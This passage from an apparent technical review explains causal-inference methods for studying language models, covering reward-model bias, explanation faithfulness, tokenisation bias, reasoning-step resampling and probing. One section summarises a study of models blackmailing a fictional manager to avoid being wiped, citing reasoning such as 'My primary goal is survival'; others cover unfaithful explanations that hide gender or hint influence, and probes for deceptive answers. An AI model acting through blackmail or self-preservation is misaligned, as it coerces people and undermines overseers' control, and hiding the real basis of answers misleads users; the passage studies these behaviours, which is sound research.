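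Lin and colleagues try to measure how far off an estimate could be. Their method combines weighting with a model that predicts the outcome, and is unbiased if either one is correct. Two quantities then limit the bias from whatever the summary of the text leaves out. One is the average squared error of the outcome predictions (σ²), which measures fidelity, and the other is the average squared weight (ν²), which measures overlap:

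|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

The analyst has to guess C_Y and C_D, which express how much the omitted language would have helped to predict the outcome and the treatment. The bound is only as reliable as these guesses. To inform them, the analyst can deliberately leave something important out of the summary and see how much worse the predictions get.

In a simulation with Amazon reviews, the researchers built the outcome from ten categories of words and estimated the effect of one category at a time. As they adjusted for more of the other nine, the estimates moved towards the truth and overlap got only slightly worse. They also compared two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, using Reddit posts by people taking one or the other, and took the true difference between the drugs from a clinical trial. This test was less conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval contained both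 the true difference and zero whichever summary of the posts they used. One detailed embedding, MPNet, had especially poor overlap, and compressing it to 200 numbers moved its estimate into the range that the trial supports.

### Residualised embeddings

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use sparse autoencoder features to steer a language model into writing texts with more or less of a treatment attribute, such as insults. Steering usually changes other attributes too, so they still need to adjust for the rest of the text. They do this by removing the treatment from the text's embedding, a step called *residualisation*, in which they predict each number in the embedding from the treatment and subtract the prediction. A simpler variant drops the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the texts vary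 most, because it carries most of the information about the treatment.

The bias is provably at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the other attributes still differ between treated and untreated texts after the adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome responds to such differences. In the length example without any adjustment, δ is 0.5 and L is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual bias is 0.1.

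The researchers generated 607,500 texts with three language models and simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Estimates that adjusted for the raw embeddings were off by about 4 on average. The average error was between 1.2 and 1.6 with the residualised embeddings, depending on the language model, and between 1.0 and 1.2 with the first component dropped. These figures exclude features that responded poorly to steering. For such features in Qwen 2.5 7B, subtracting predictions produced an average error of 379, compared with 1.8 for the raw embeddings.

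The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because residualising can also remove the information needed to adjust for confounding. In the length example, if long prompts are coded as 1 and short ones as 0, subtracting each group's average gives 0.2 and −0.8 for polite prompts, and 0.7 and −0.3 for rude ones. These residuals average zero in both groups, so a linear regression on politeness and residual length has no difference in length to correct for and returns the raw difference of 0.2. A more flexible method could identify the polite prompts from the four residual values, which brings back the overlap problem.

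The simulations could not have revealed this weakness, because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings. Any confounder that residualising removes therefore had no influence on the outcome. Their results show that adjusting for raw embeddings makes estimates worse, but they don't show that adjusting for residualised embeddings corrects for confounding in real data.

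### When a model is the reader

Human readers choose what they read, and their age, mood or politics may affect both the choice and their reaction. Randomly assigning texts to readers removes this confounding. The problem hardly arises with a language model, because the model responds to whatever prompt it gets.

Randomly assigning whole texts does not separate the attributes within them. If a researcher draws prompts at random from the collection in the length example and runs each one through the model, the polite prompts will still be longer, and the difference will still be about 0.2. To vary politeness alone, the researcher needs a polite and a rude version of the same request.

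One way to separate politeness from other attributes, such as length, is to write prompts from a template, with equal numbers of polite long, polite short, rude long and rude short ones. This removes the correlation between politeness and length, but not correlations with attributes that nobody thought to include. Another way is to tell a language model to change the politeness of each text and nothing else. This doesn't require a list of attributes to balance, but language models don't follow the instruction perfectly.

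### Rewriting a text twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for these imperfect rewrites. They used it to study *reward models*, which score a chat model's responses in place of human judges during training. Developers want to know what a reward model rewards, but comparing its average scores for, say, positive and negative responses can mislead them, because the negative ones may also contain more typos.

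One test shows how rewriting can go wrong. It used IMDB film reviews, with typos added only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should make no difference to the score. One review full of typos began with "It" and scored −7.6. When asked to make it begin with a consonant, GPT-4o dropped the "It" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the typos explain the whole difference.

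RATE asks the rewriter to change the text back and compares the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite of this review began with "It" again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. In symbols, for a text y that has the attribute, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where R is the score and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. Texts that lack the attribute go through the same steps in the opposite direction, and the average over all texts is the average treatment effect.

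The researchers prove that this works under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. The vowel test satisfies the first assumption, since GPT-4o corrects typos whichever letter it is asked to start with, but a politeness test might not. Suppose a rewriter makes 80% of prompts long when it makes them polite, and 30% when it makes them rude. The polite and rude rewrites then still differ in length, and in the example RATE would report 0.2 instead of 0.1. A researcher can detect this by comparing the lengths of the two sets of rewrites, but such checks are only possible for attributes that somebody thinks to measure.

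Reber and colleagues ran two tests in which they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first, they added more and more typos to the reviews that began with vowels. The simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In the second, they estimated the effect of a review's length on a classifier that rates how positive the review is. This effect should be close to zero. As they made longer reviews more likely to be positive, the estimate from the simple comparison changed a great deal, the estimate from the single rewrite drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's estimate did not change.

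On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Researchers had often criticised reward models for favouring long answers, but RATE's estimates suggest that much of this apparent bias came from how researchers measured it. One of the models was a revision of another, meant to fix several biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the revision achieved less than it seemed to, and the revised model may have begun to penalise complexity.

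No test can fully establish that a rewrite is good, because nobody has the perfect version to compare it with, and the researchers accept that this remains a matter of judgement. In one of their examples, a reviewer gave a bad film "a 2 instead of a 1", and GPT-4o rewrote the review as high praise but left the rating at 2. The rewrite changes the sentiment and little else, as instructed, but hardly anyone would write such a review. Changing the rating too would make the text more natural, but it would isolate the effect of sentiment less well.

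### Comparing a model's reasons with the measured effects

Chat models often give reasons for their answers. A researcher can edit one concept in a question at a time to test whether the concepts a model mentions are the ones that affect its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) begins with a question about two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

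To do this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and then remove them or change their values. They define two numbers for each concept:

- its *causal effect* is the average distance between the model's distribution of answers to the original question and to the edited versions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical
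- its *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer

The *faithfulness* of a model's explanations is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high if the model tends to mention the concepts that change its answers and to leave out those that don't.

The researchers tested three models that were current in 2024 on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 responses to each version of a question.

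| Model | Faithfulness, stereotype questions | Faithfulness, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The 90% credible intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the stereotype questions, and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is uncertain. On five stereotype questions where the text made the answer clear, all three models scored 0.95.

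Individual questions are more informative than the averages. One describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man asking for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. Wealth had a causal effect of 0.64, and none of the explanations cited it. The researchers attribute the refusal to choose to safety training. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show why mentioning wealth changed the answer.

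In a medical question about a cheerleader who had collapsed, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

What we can conclude from these figures depends on how the questions were edited. Swapping the genders in the nursing question changed only the words for gender, so the result is hard to attribute to anything else. For the other questions, Matton and colleagues compared the originals with GPT-4o's edited versions, which is the single-rewrite comparison that RATE was designed to correct. If GPT-4o also tidied the wording, some of the measured effect could come from that. Comparing each edited question with a version in which GPT-4o had changed the attribute back would cancel out the errors it makes in both directions.

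The method also assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, and the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. In the medical question, the patient is anorexic and refuses hospital meals. If an editor deletes only the refusal, the model may infer it from the diagnosis and give the same answer, so the refusal would seem to have no effect. An explanation that mentioned the refusal would then count as unfaithful, even if the model had relied on it. The researchers suggest editing several concepts at once in future work, which would show whether the answer changes when both the diagnosis and the refusal are missing.

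## Interference between tokens and between reasoning steps

The case of the anorexic patient shows that the effect of changing one part of a text can depend on the other parts. Whether this violates the no-interference condition depends on what counts as a unit.

### Tokens or whole prompts

Suppose a model scores how positive a phrase is on a scale from −1 to +1, and gives these (invented) scores:

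| | "good" | "bad" | Effect of "good" rather than "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| after "very" | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| after "not" | −0.6 | +0.4 | −1 |

A researcher could treat each token position as a unit, with the word at that position as the treatment and the model's score after reading that far as the outcome. The no-interference assumption then fails, because attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. "Good" in second position has no single potential outcome, because it scores +1 or −0.6 depending on the word before it.

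*Correlation or Causation* (2025) notes that this interference runs in only one direction, because a token can depend only on those to its left. In a vaccine trial, by contrast, two friends can infect each other. Even so, with two possible words at each of 20 positions, the last position has over a million potential outcomes, instead of the two it would have without interference.

The interference disappears if the researcher treats the whole prompt as the unit and sends each prompt in a separate call, because the words in one prompt then can't affect the score of another. There are now four treatments ("very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad"), each with one outcome. The two words in a prompt can still interact, as parts of the same treatment. The model and its scores are the same as before, but the researcher can now define every effect in the table.

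The calls have to be separate. Putting ten test questions into one prompt to save money brings interference back, because the model reads the earlier questions before it answers the later ones. A chat assistant that remembers previous conversations causes the same problem.

### Averaging over contexts

Averaging the two effects of "good" gives +0.5, which describes neither context. No phrase in the table changes by 0.5 when "good" replaces "bad". The average also depends on how common each context is. If a share *p* of the phrases begin with "very", it is

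2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

The average effect of "good" is +1.7 when 90% of the phrases begin with "very", zero when a third do, and −0.7 when a tenth do. Two studies of the same model could disagree about whether "good" raises the score because one used enthusiastic reviews and the other grudging ones. As with an isolated effect, a study needs to describe the contexts it averaged over.

A factorial design tests every combination of the changes, so it shows whether a change's average effect hides differences that depend on the other changes. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) tested all four combinations of two features of a message inserted into a model's context. The message was either impersonal or in the first person, and its language was either technical or relational. Only the first-person relational message changed the model's behaviour.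 A researcher who started from the impersonal technical message and changed one feature at a time would have found no effect of either. The drawback is the number of combinations to test, since ten features with two values each make 1,024.

Sometimes the token has to remain the unit, for example when the question is which words in a long document matter. The researcher can then model each token's exposure to the others by assuming that they matter only through some summary. Vaccine researchers do this when they assume that a person's friends matter only through the share who are vaccinated. For "good" and "bad", the summary might be whether a negation comes earlier in the clause. That cuts the million potential outcomes to four, but it gives wrong answers for "hardly good" if the list of negations leaves out "hardly".

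Attention weights record how much each position draws on the others, but they can be a poor measure of exposure. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, a scrambled version of the message got the most attention but had no effect on behaviour.

### A randomised trial of prompt formats

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, used whole prompts in separate calls and stated the no-interference assumption. In the trial, Panossian asked two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, to turn verbal accounts of psychological theories into small programs. Some prompts presented the theory in connected prose, while others put the same statements under labels such as "HOLD FIXED" and "INTERVENE". Panossian expected the labels to make the two models' programs for the same theory more alike.

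The trial had 16 blocks with two slots each. A random bit for each block determined which slot got labels and which got prose. Each slot consisted of ten calls, one for each combination of two models and five theories, for 320 calls in all. The no-interference assumption is that a slot's programs depend only on that slot's format. Panossian notes that this can't be tested with the collected data, but it is easy to believe because the calls shared no conversation or memory.

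The choice of unit also determines how much evidence the trial provides. In each block, a single random bit determined the format of each of the two slots, and all ten calls in a slot used that slot's format. Panossian therefore counts 16 independent assignments, not 320, and tests the results against all 65,536 possible combinations of the 16 bits.

The trial did not support the hypothesis. In attempts to match one model's program with the other model's program for the same theory, the correct match scored higher than the alternatives between 47% and 52% of the time, which is about chance and well below the 80% target. One measure of direct similarity improved in tests that changed two of a program's inputs at once, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on how the responses were scaled. The labels, capitals, bullets and layout always changed together, so even a clear effect could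 only have been attributed to all of them combined. Separating their effects would require a factorial design.

### Tokenisation bias

Separate calls don't prevent interference when the units are entries in one model's vocabulary. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's predictions change when a string such as "hello" is a single token instead of two, "he" and "llo". A perfect model would give the characters the same probability either way.

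Comparing strings in the vocabulary with strings outside it would be confounded, because the vocabulary is built from common strings. The usual algorithm repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose, such as 32,000. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, so the last strings to get in should be much like the first to miss out, apart from the effect of being in the vocabulary.

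Lesci and colleagues exploit this with a *regression discontinuity design*, which looks for a jump at a cutoff. They ranked the strings by when the algorithm would add them, took a window of 5,000 around the cutoff, and fitted

Y = α + β · rank/1000 + ψ · W + error.

Y is the average log-probability that the trained model gives to the string's characters, and W is 1 if the string is in the vocabulary and 0 otherwise. The line α + β · rank/1000 captures the gradual change in Y from more common to rarer strings, and ψ is the jump in Y for strings in the vocabulary. In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings in the vocabulary and −10.60 for the others. This jump of 2.88 makes the characters more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1, which makes them about 2.7 times as probable.

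The strings interfere with each other when one contains another. If "hello" enters the vocabulary, the tokenizer stops splitting it into "he" and "llo", so the model sees the token "he" less often in training. Lesci and colleagues therefore drop any string that is part of a longer one in the vocabulary. This removes the most direct interference, but probably not all of it, since the strings share one network and one training run. How well the model predicts "llo" after "he" also depends on how many other words the tokenizer splits into those pieces.

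Dropping nested strings also narrows what the estimate covers. It applies to strings that rank near the cutoff and aren't part of longer tokens. It may not hold for the most common words, although the effect was similar with vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, whose cutoffs fall among strings with very different frequencies.

### Resampling a reasoning step

When a model reasons in writing, it produces each step after reading the earlier ones, so changing one sentence can change the wording of later sentences and whether the model writes them at all. If each sentence is a unit, interference is unavoidable. The remedy is again a larger unit, such as one run of the model from a given point, with the next sentence as the treatment and the final answer as the outcome. The later sentences are then part of how the treatment affects the answer.

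Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance in this way. They took ten hard maths problems and collected one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence S, the procedure is:

1. Keep the trace up to and including S, and let the model finish it 100 times.
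2. Keep the trace up to just before S, and let the model write a new sentence and finish 100 times.
3. Discard the runs from step 2 in which the new sentence is too similar in meaning to S.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers:

importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model gets the right answer in 80% of runs with S and 40% with a different sentence, and its wrong answers are all the same, the importance of S is 0.38. The importance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether S helped.

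Sampling from the model randomizes this experiment. The text before S is the same in every run, so only chance decides which sentence comes next, and nothing earlier can confound the comparison. Overlap can still be a problem, because if the model writes something like S almost every time, few runs remain after step 3. A sentence's importance also depends partly on what else the model might have written, since "a different sentence" covers all of those alternatives.

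Earlier researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This makes calculations seem more important than plans, because a good plan doesn't help if the model can't carry it out. With resampling, sentences that plan or reconsider were more important than calculations, many of which follow predictably from an earlier plan.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The share of runs that end in the right answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 does not reveal this jump, because the model has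 not yet done the conversion.

A sentence can also predict an answer without causing it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. By contrast, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the share of yes decisions by 1 to 8 percentage points on all eight CVs.

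### When a deleted step comes back

After a researcher removes an idea from a model's reasoning, the model may repeat it, or may not need it because other steps contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from intervening on one step at a time and attributes them to this redundancy among steps. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully account for answers that several steps could each have produced.

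Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly. They remove a sentence and let the model continue. If a similar sentence appears later, they resample from there, repeating this until no similar sentence appears. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's *resilience*. They then recompute the sentence's importance using only runs in which nothing similar appears in its original position or later.

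This second measure addresses a more useful question, but random sampling protects it less from confounding. The next sentence is sampled at random, but whether an idea ever returns depends on everything the model writes afterwards. In runs that never return to a plan for blackmail, the model may have found a better plan. Comparing these runs with the original then mixes the effect of removing the sentence with the effect of the better plan.

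### Self-preservation and blackmail

The main test case is a fictional scenario that Anthropic researchers designed. A model acts as a company's email assistant and learns from emails that a manager named Kyle is about to wipe it and replace it with another system. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, and their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

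Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds of resampling. When the idea did not return, their importance, measured as a divergence, was only 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that would otherwise blackmail in half of its runs, a divergence of 0.002 is a change of about three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had given all kinds of sentence roughly similar importance.

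Selecting runs in which an idea does not reappear is more likely to exaggerate an effect than to hide one, so it casts more doubt on the result for plans than on the result for self-preservation. Inserting sentences about self-preservation also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

The researchers call this a null finding and don't treat it as definitive. The experiment varied whether the model wrote a sentence about survival, while the emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout. A model could respond to the threat without ever mentioning its survival, just as it can infer a refusal of meals from a diagnosis. The experiment is good evidence that these sentences make little difference to the decision. Testing whether the threat itself matters would require changing the emails.

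An influence can also spread over so many steps that no single step shows it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They chose 40 reasoning traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied opening sentences from each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. Someone who removed one sentence at a time could easily conclude that none mattered.

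### Hand-edited and resampled text

Researchers have often tested a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting *on-policy* text, which the model could plausibly have produced at that point. To insert a doubt, for instance, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those that expressed doubt. They compared these with doubts they wrote by hand or took from other traces.

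In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the hand-written and borrowed sentences mostly had effects near zero on the final decision. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and a few eliminated the behaviour entirely. The immediate effects on the reasoning were less clear-cut:

| | Ignored, hand-written | Ignored, resampled | Changed the plan, hand-written | Changed the plan, resampled |
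|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Maths problems | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

On maths problems, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than hand-written ones, although the resampled ones had a slightly larger average effect on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that corrections to a calculation depend less on context than doubts about a strategy do.

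Resampled sentences may have a larger effect than hand-written ones partly because of what they say, and not only because they are more natural. One resampled sentence called the plan the model had just considered "speculative", a more specific objection than the hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this." Resampling shows what happens when the model itself comes to doubt a plan, but the small effect of hand-written text is the relevant result for a developer who wants to insert a standard warning into a model's reasoning.

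Another possible explanation is that models recognise inserted text as foreign. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open-weight models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered half of the reasoning traces and told the models that someone might have tampered with their reasoning. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was usually only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or replaced all of it with another model's reasoning. Without the warning, accuracy was no better than chance. The models did better when told that a trace contained an irrelevant sentence and asked to locate it, succeeding 42.5% to 89.5% of the time.

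These results make deliberate resistance to edits an unlikely explanation, at least for these models. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models, whose developers don't let users supply the beginning of the reasoning. A model may also react to inserted text without being able to report that it was inserted. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) measures reacting and reporting separately. It uses harmless questions about preferences, because a model that refuses to continue a text about taking over the world could be refusing harmful content or could have recognised that it didn't write the text.

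### Holding the later steps fixed

Resampling measures a step's total effect, including its effects through later steps. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher has to keep the later text the same. Bogdan and colleagues did this by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different effects, but blocking attention also puts the model in an unusual state, as the researchers acknowledge.

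In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete the sentence from the text instead. They measure how much less probable each later sentence becomes, then fit a model in which every earlier sentence adds a fixed amount to the later sentence's log-probability. This method explains one trace, whereas resampling describes the range of traces a model might produce. It also takes much less compute, because the model only has to read each shortened text once.

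A model that adds up a fixed amount for each sentence ignores interactions between sentences. In the earlier example, two sentences both give a journey time of 51 minutes. If deleting either one alone leaves the log-probability of the next step unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by 4, then deleting one sentence at a time gives each a score of zero. Fitting the additive model to all four combinations gives each a score of 2, which wrongly predicts a loss of 2 from deleting just one. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that deletes random pairs, as many as there are sentences. In a text of 144 sentences, that covers about 1.4% of the possible pairs, so it would probably miss the pair that gives the journey time.

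A token can directly affect text that comes much later. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied the first token of the reasoning in three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. These models usually begin with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer. The difference remains when researchers force the model to start with a given word, so question difficulty can't fully explain it.

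The first word might lead to longer reasoning only because it changes the early text that follows. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced only the first token of an existing trace, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. On school maths problems, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit had not simply broken the model's reasoning. The effect was much weaker on programming problems, where similar replacements shortened the remaining reasoning by 5% to 13%.

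This edit is also off-policy, because the 199 tokens came from a trace with a different opening, but it had a large effect. So hand-editing a trace doesn't always understate how much a step matters.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the positions where the first token made a difference. On average, a tenth of the positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the change in the model's predictions. Blocking attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions reduced the difference in length between traces that began with "First" and those that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position had a smaller effect, even though it changed more positions.

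## Information that can be read from activations but may not be used

Unlike blocking attention to a token, probing doesn't change what the model computes, so a probe's success shows only an association between the activations and the property it predicts. Such associations are easy to find, because the model computes every activation from the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists three ways an accurate probe can mislead. It may detect something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may never use the property, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

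### Two correlated directions

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. a is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, while b is +1 for requests that mention a weapon and −1 for the rest. a and b are equal on 90% of requests. Later layers use only a, and the model refuses whenever a is above zero.

A probe that looks only at b predicts refusal with 90% accuracy. But setting b to any value doesn't change any of the refusals, while setting a to −1 removes them all. Testing the probe on more prompts would only give a more precise estimate of its accuracy.

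A trained probe may also mix the two numbers, with a direction such as (0.8, 0.6). Adding 1.5 units of this direction to a harmless request raises a from −1 to 0.2, so the model refuses. The steering works even though the b part of the direction contributes nothing.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for such mixtures in a probe for truthfulness. They told Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open-weight Google model, to answer deceptively when labeling statements true or false. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, and ranked the features once by how closely they align with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

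Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. This comparison is partly circular, since the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Still, the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features affected the answers.

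### Readable early, effective late

Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if nothing reads it.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, compared the layers where a property is readable with the layers where changing it has an effect. They had Llama 3.3 70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a study, as characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. The characters never stated their credentials, so the model had to infer its partner's expertise from their writing. At layer 8 of 80, a probe identified the partner's expertise level, out of four, 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a classifier given only surface features of the text. By layer 40 the probe was close to chance.

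The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise. They added the difference between the two activations to one conversation, the target, to make it resemble the other, the source. They measured the effect as

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target),

where p is the probability that a probe at the last layer gives to the source's expertise level. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. Because this measure relies on another probe, the model's output is a useful check. Patches in late layers replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while patches at layer 8 replaced almost none.

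The effect must rise somewhat with depth, because a patch at the last layer reproduces the source's activation and so has an effect of 1 by construction. The model might also use the information at layer 8 and then read the partner's messages again in later layers, which could undo a change at a single position. Okamoto and Sarti call the study an initial demonstration, since it covers one model and a small set of synthetic conversations.

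*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports two mismatches between probing and intervention results in models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the whole activation succeeded at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. In BAGEL, the probed property was readable only in certain layers, and changing the activation along the probed direction had no effect.

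### What the probe learns for itself

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may learn to work out the labels itself. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 finding by Hewitt and Liang that probes can beat chance even on meaningless labels. If every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, for instance, a probe can recognise the word from the activation and memorise its label. Researchers can guard against this by comparing a probe's accuracy on real and meaningless labels. They can also use only very simple probes, but these miss anything the model stores in a more complicated form.

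Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, separate the probe's contribution from the model's. They trained a small language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training texts gave the first and last states of the grid but none in between. They then trained a probe to predict the robot's position and direction in those missing states, and whether it faced a rock. A flexible probe could do this largely on its own by reading the instructions from the activations and learning to follow them.

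To find out how much the probe could do alone, Jin and Rinard trained it on the same activations to predict where the robot would be if the instructions had other meanings, such as "turn left" meaning "turn right". These meanings are no harder to learn than the real ones, but the language model had never met them. Any extra accuracy on the real meanings must therefore come from what the model learned. For their most flexible probe, the approximate results were:

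| Intermediate states | Accuracy | Accuracy due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 instructions | 51% | 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 instructions | 58% | 7 points |

The model contributed less where the probe was more accurate, so ranking the two rows by raw accuracy would have put them in the wrong order. The experiment shows that the model represents something about the intermediate states, but not that it uses this to write programs. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary language. For parts of speech, it would require knowing what texts would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

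### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) applies the idea to BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words. The paper uses a version with random weights, which has learned nothing. When this version processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations still correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations are easier to explain than the probe's result, because the paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple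 tests, and they would probably not be statistically significant with it.

The probe succeeds because even random weights give each word its own fixed vector, so the average over a sentence carries traces of words such as "awful" or "wonderful". The information about sentiment comes from the text, and random layers preserve much of it.

Sparse autoencoders can also produce features that seem meaningful when trained on random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the tokens that activated the feature in other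 examples. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially the larger ones. They fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, which removed any consistent link between tokens and activations.

The features themselves did differ. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores don't show that a network has learned anything interesting. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

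In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. So even a successful intervention is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. However, one of the restricted versions was only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so the learned part of each direction could be up to three quarters as long as the random part.

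### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing each result with what the same method finds in randomised networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score T, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights and apply the method to each.
3. Count the copies that score at least T, and compute

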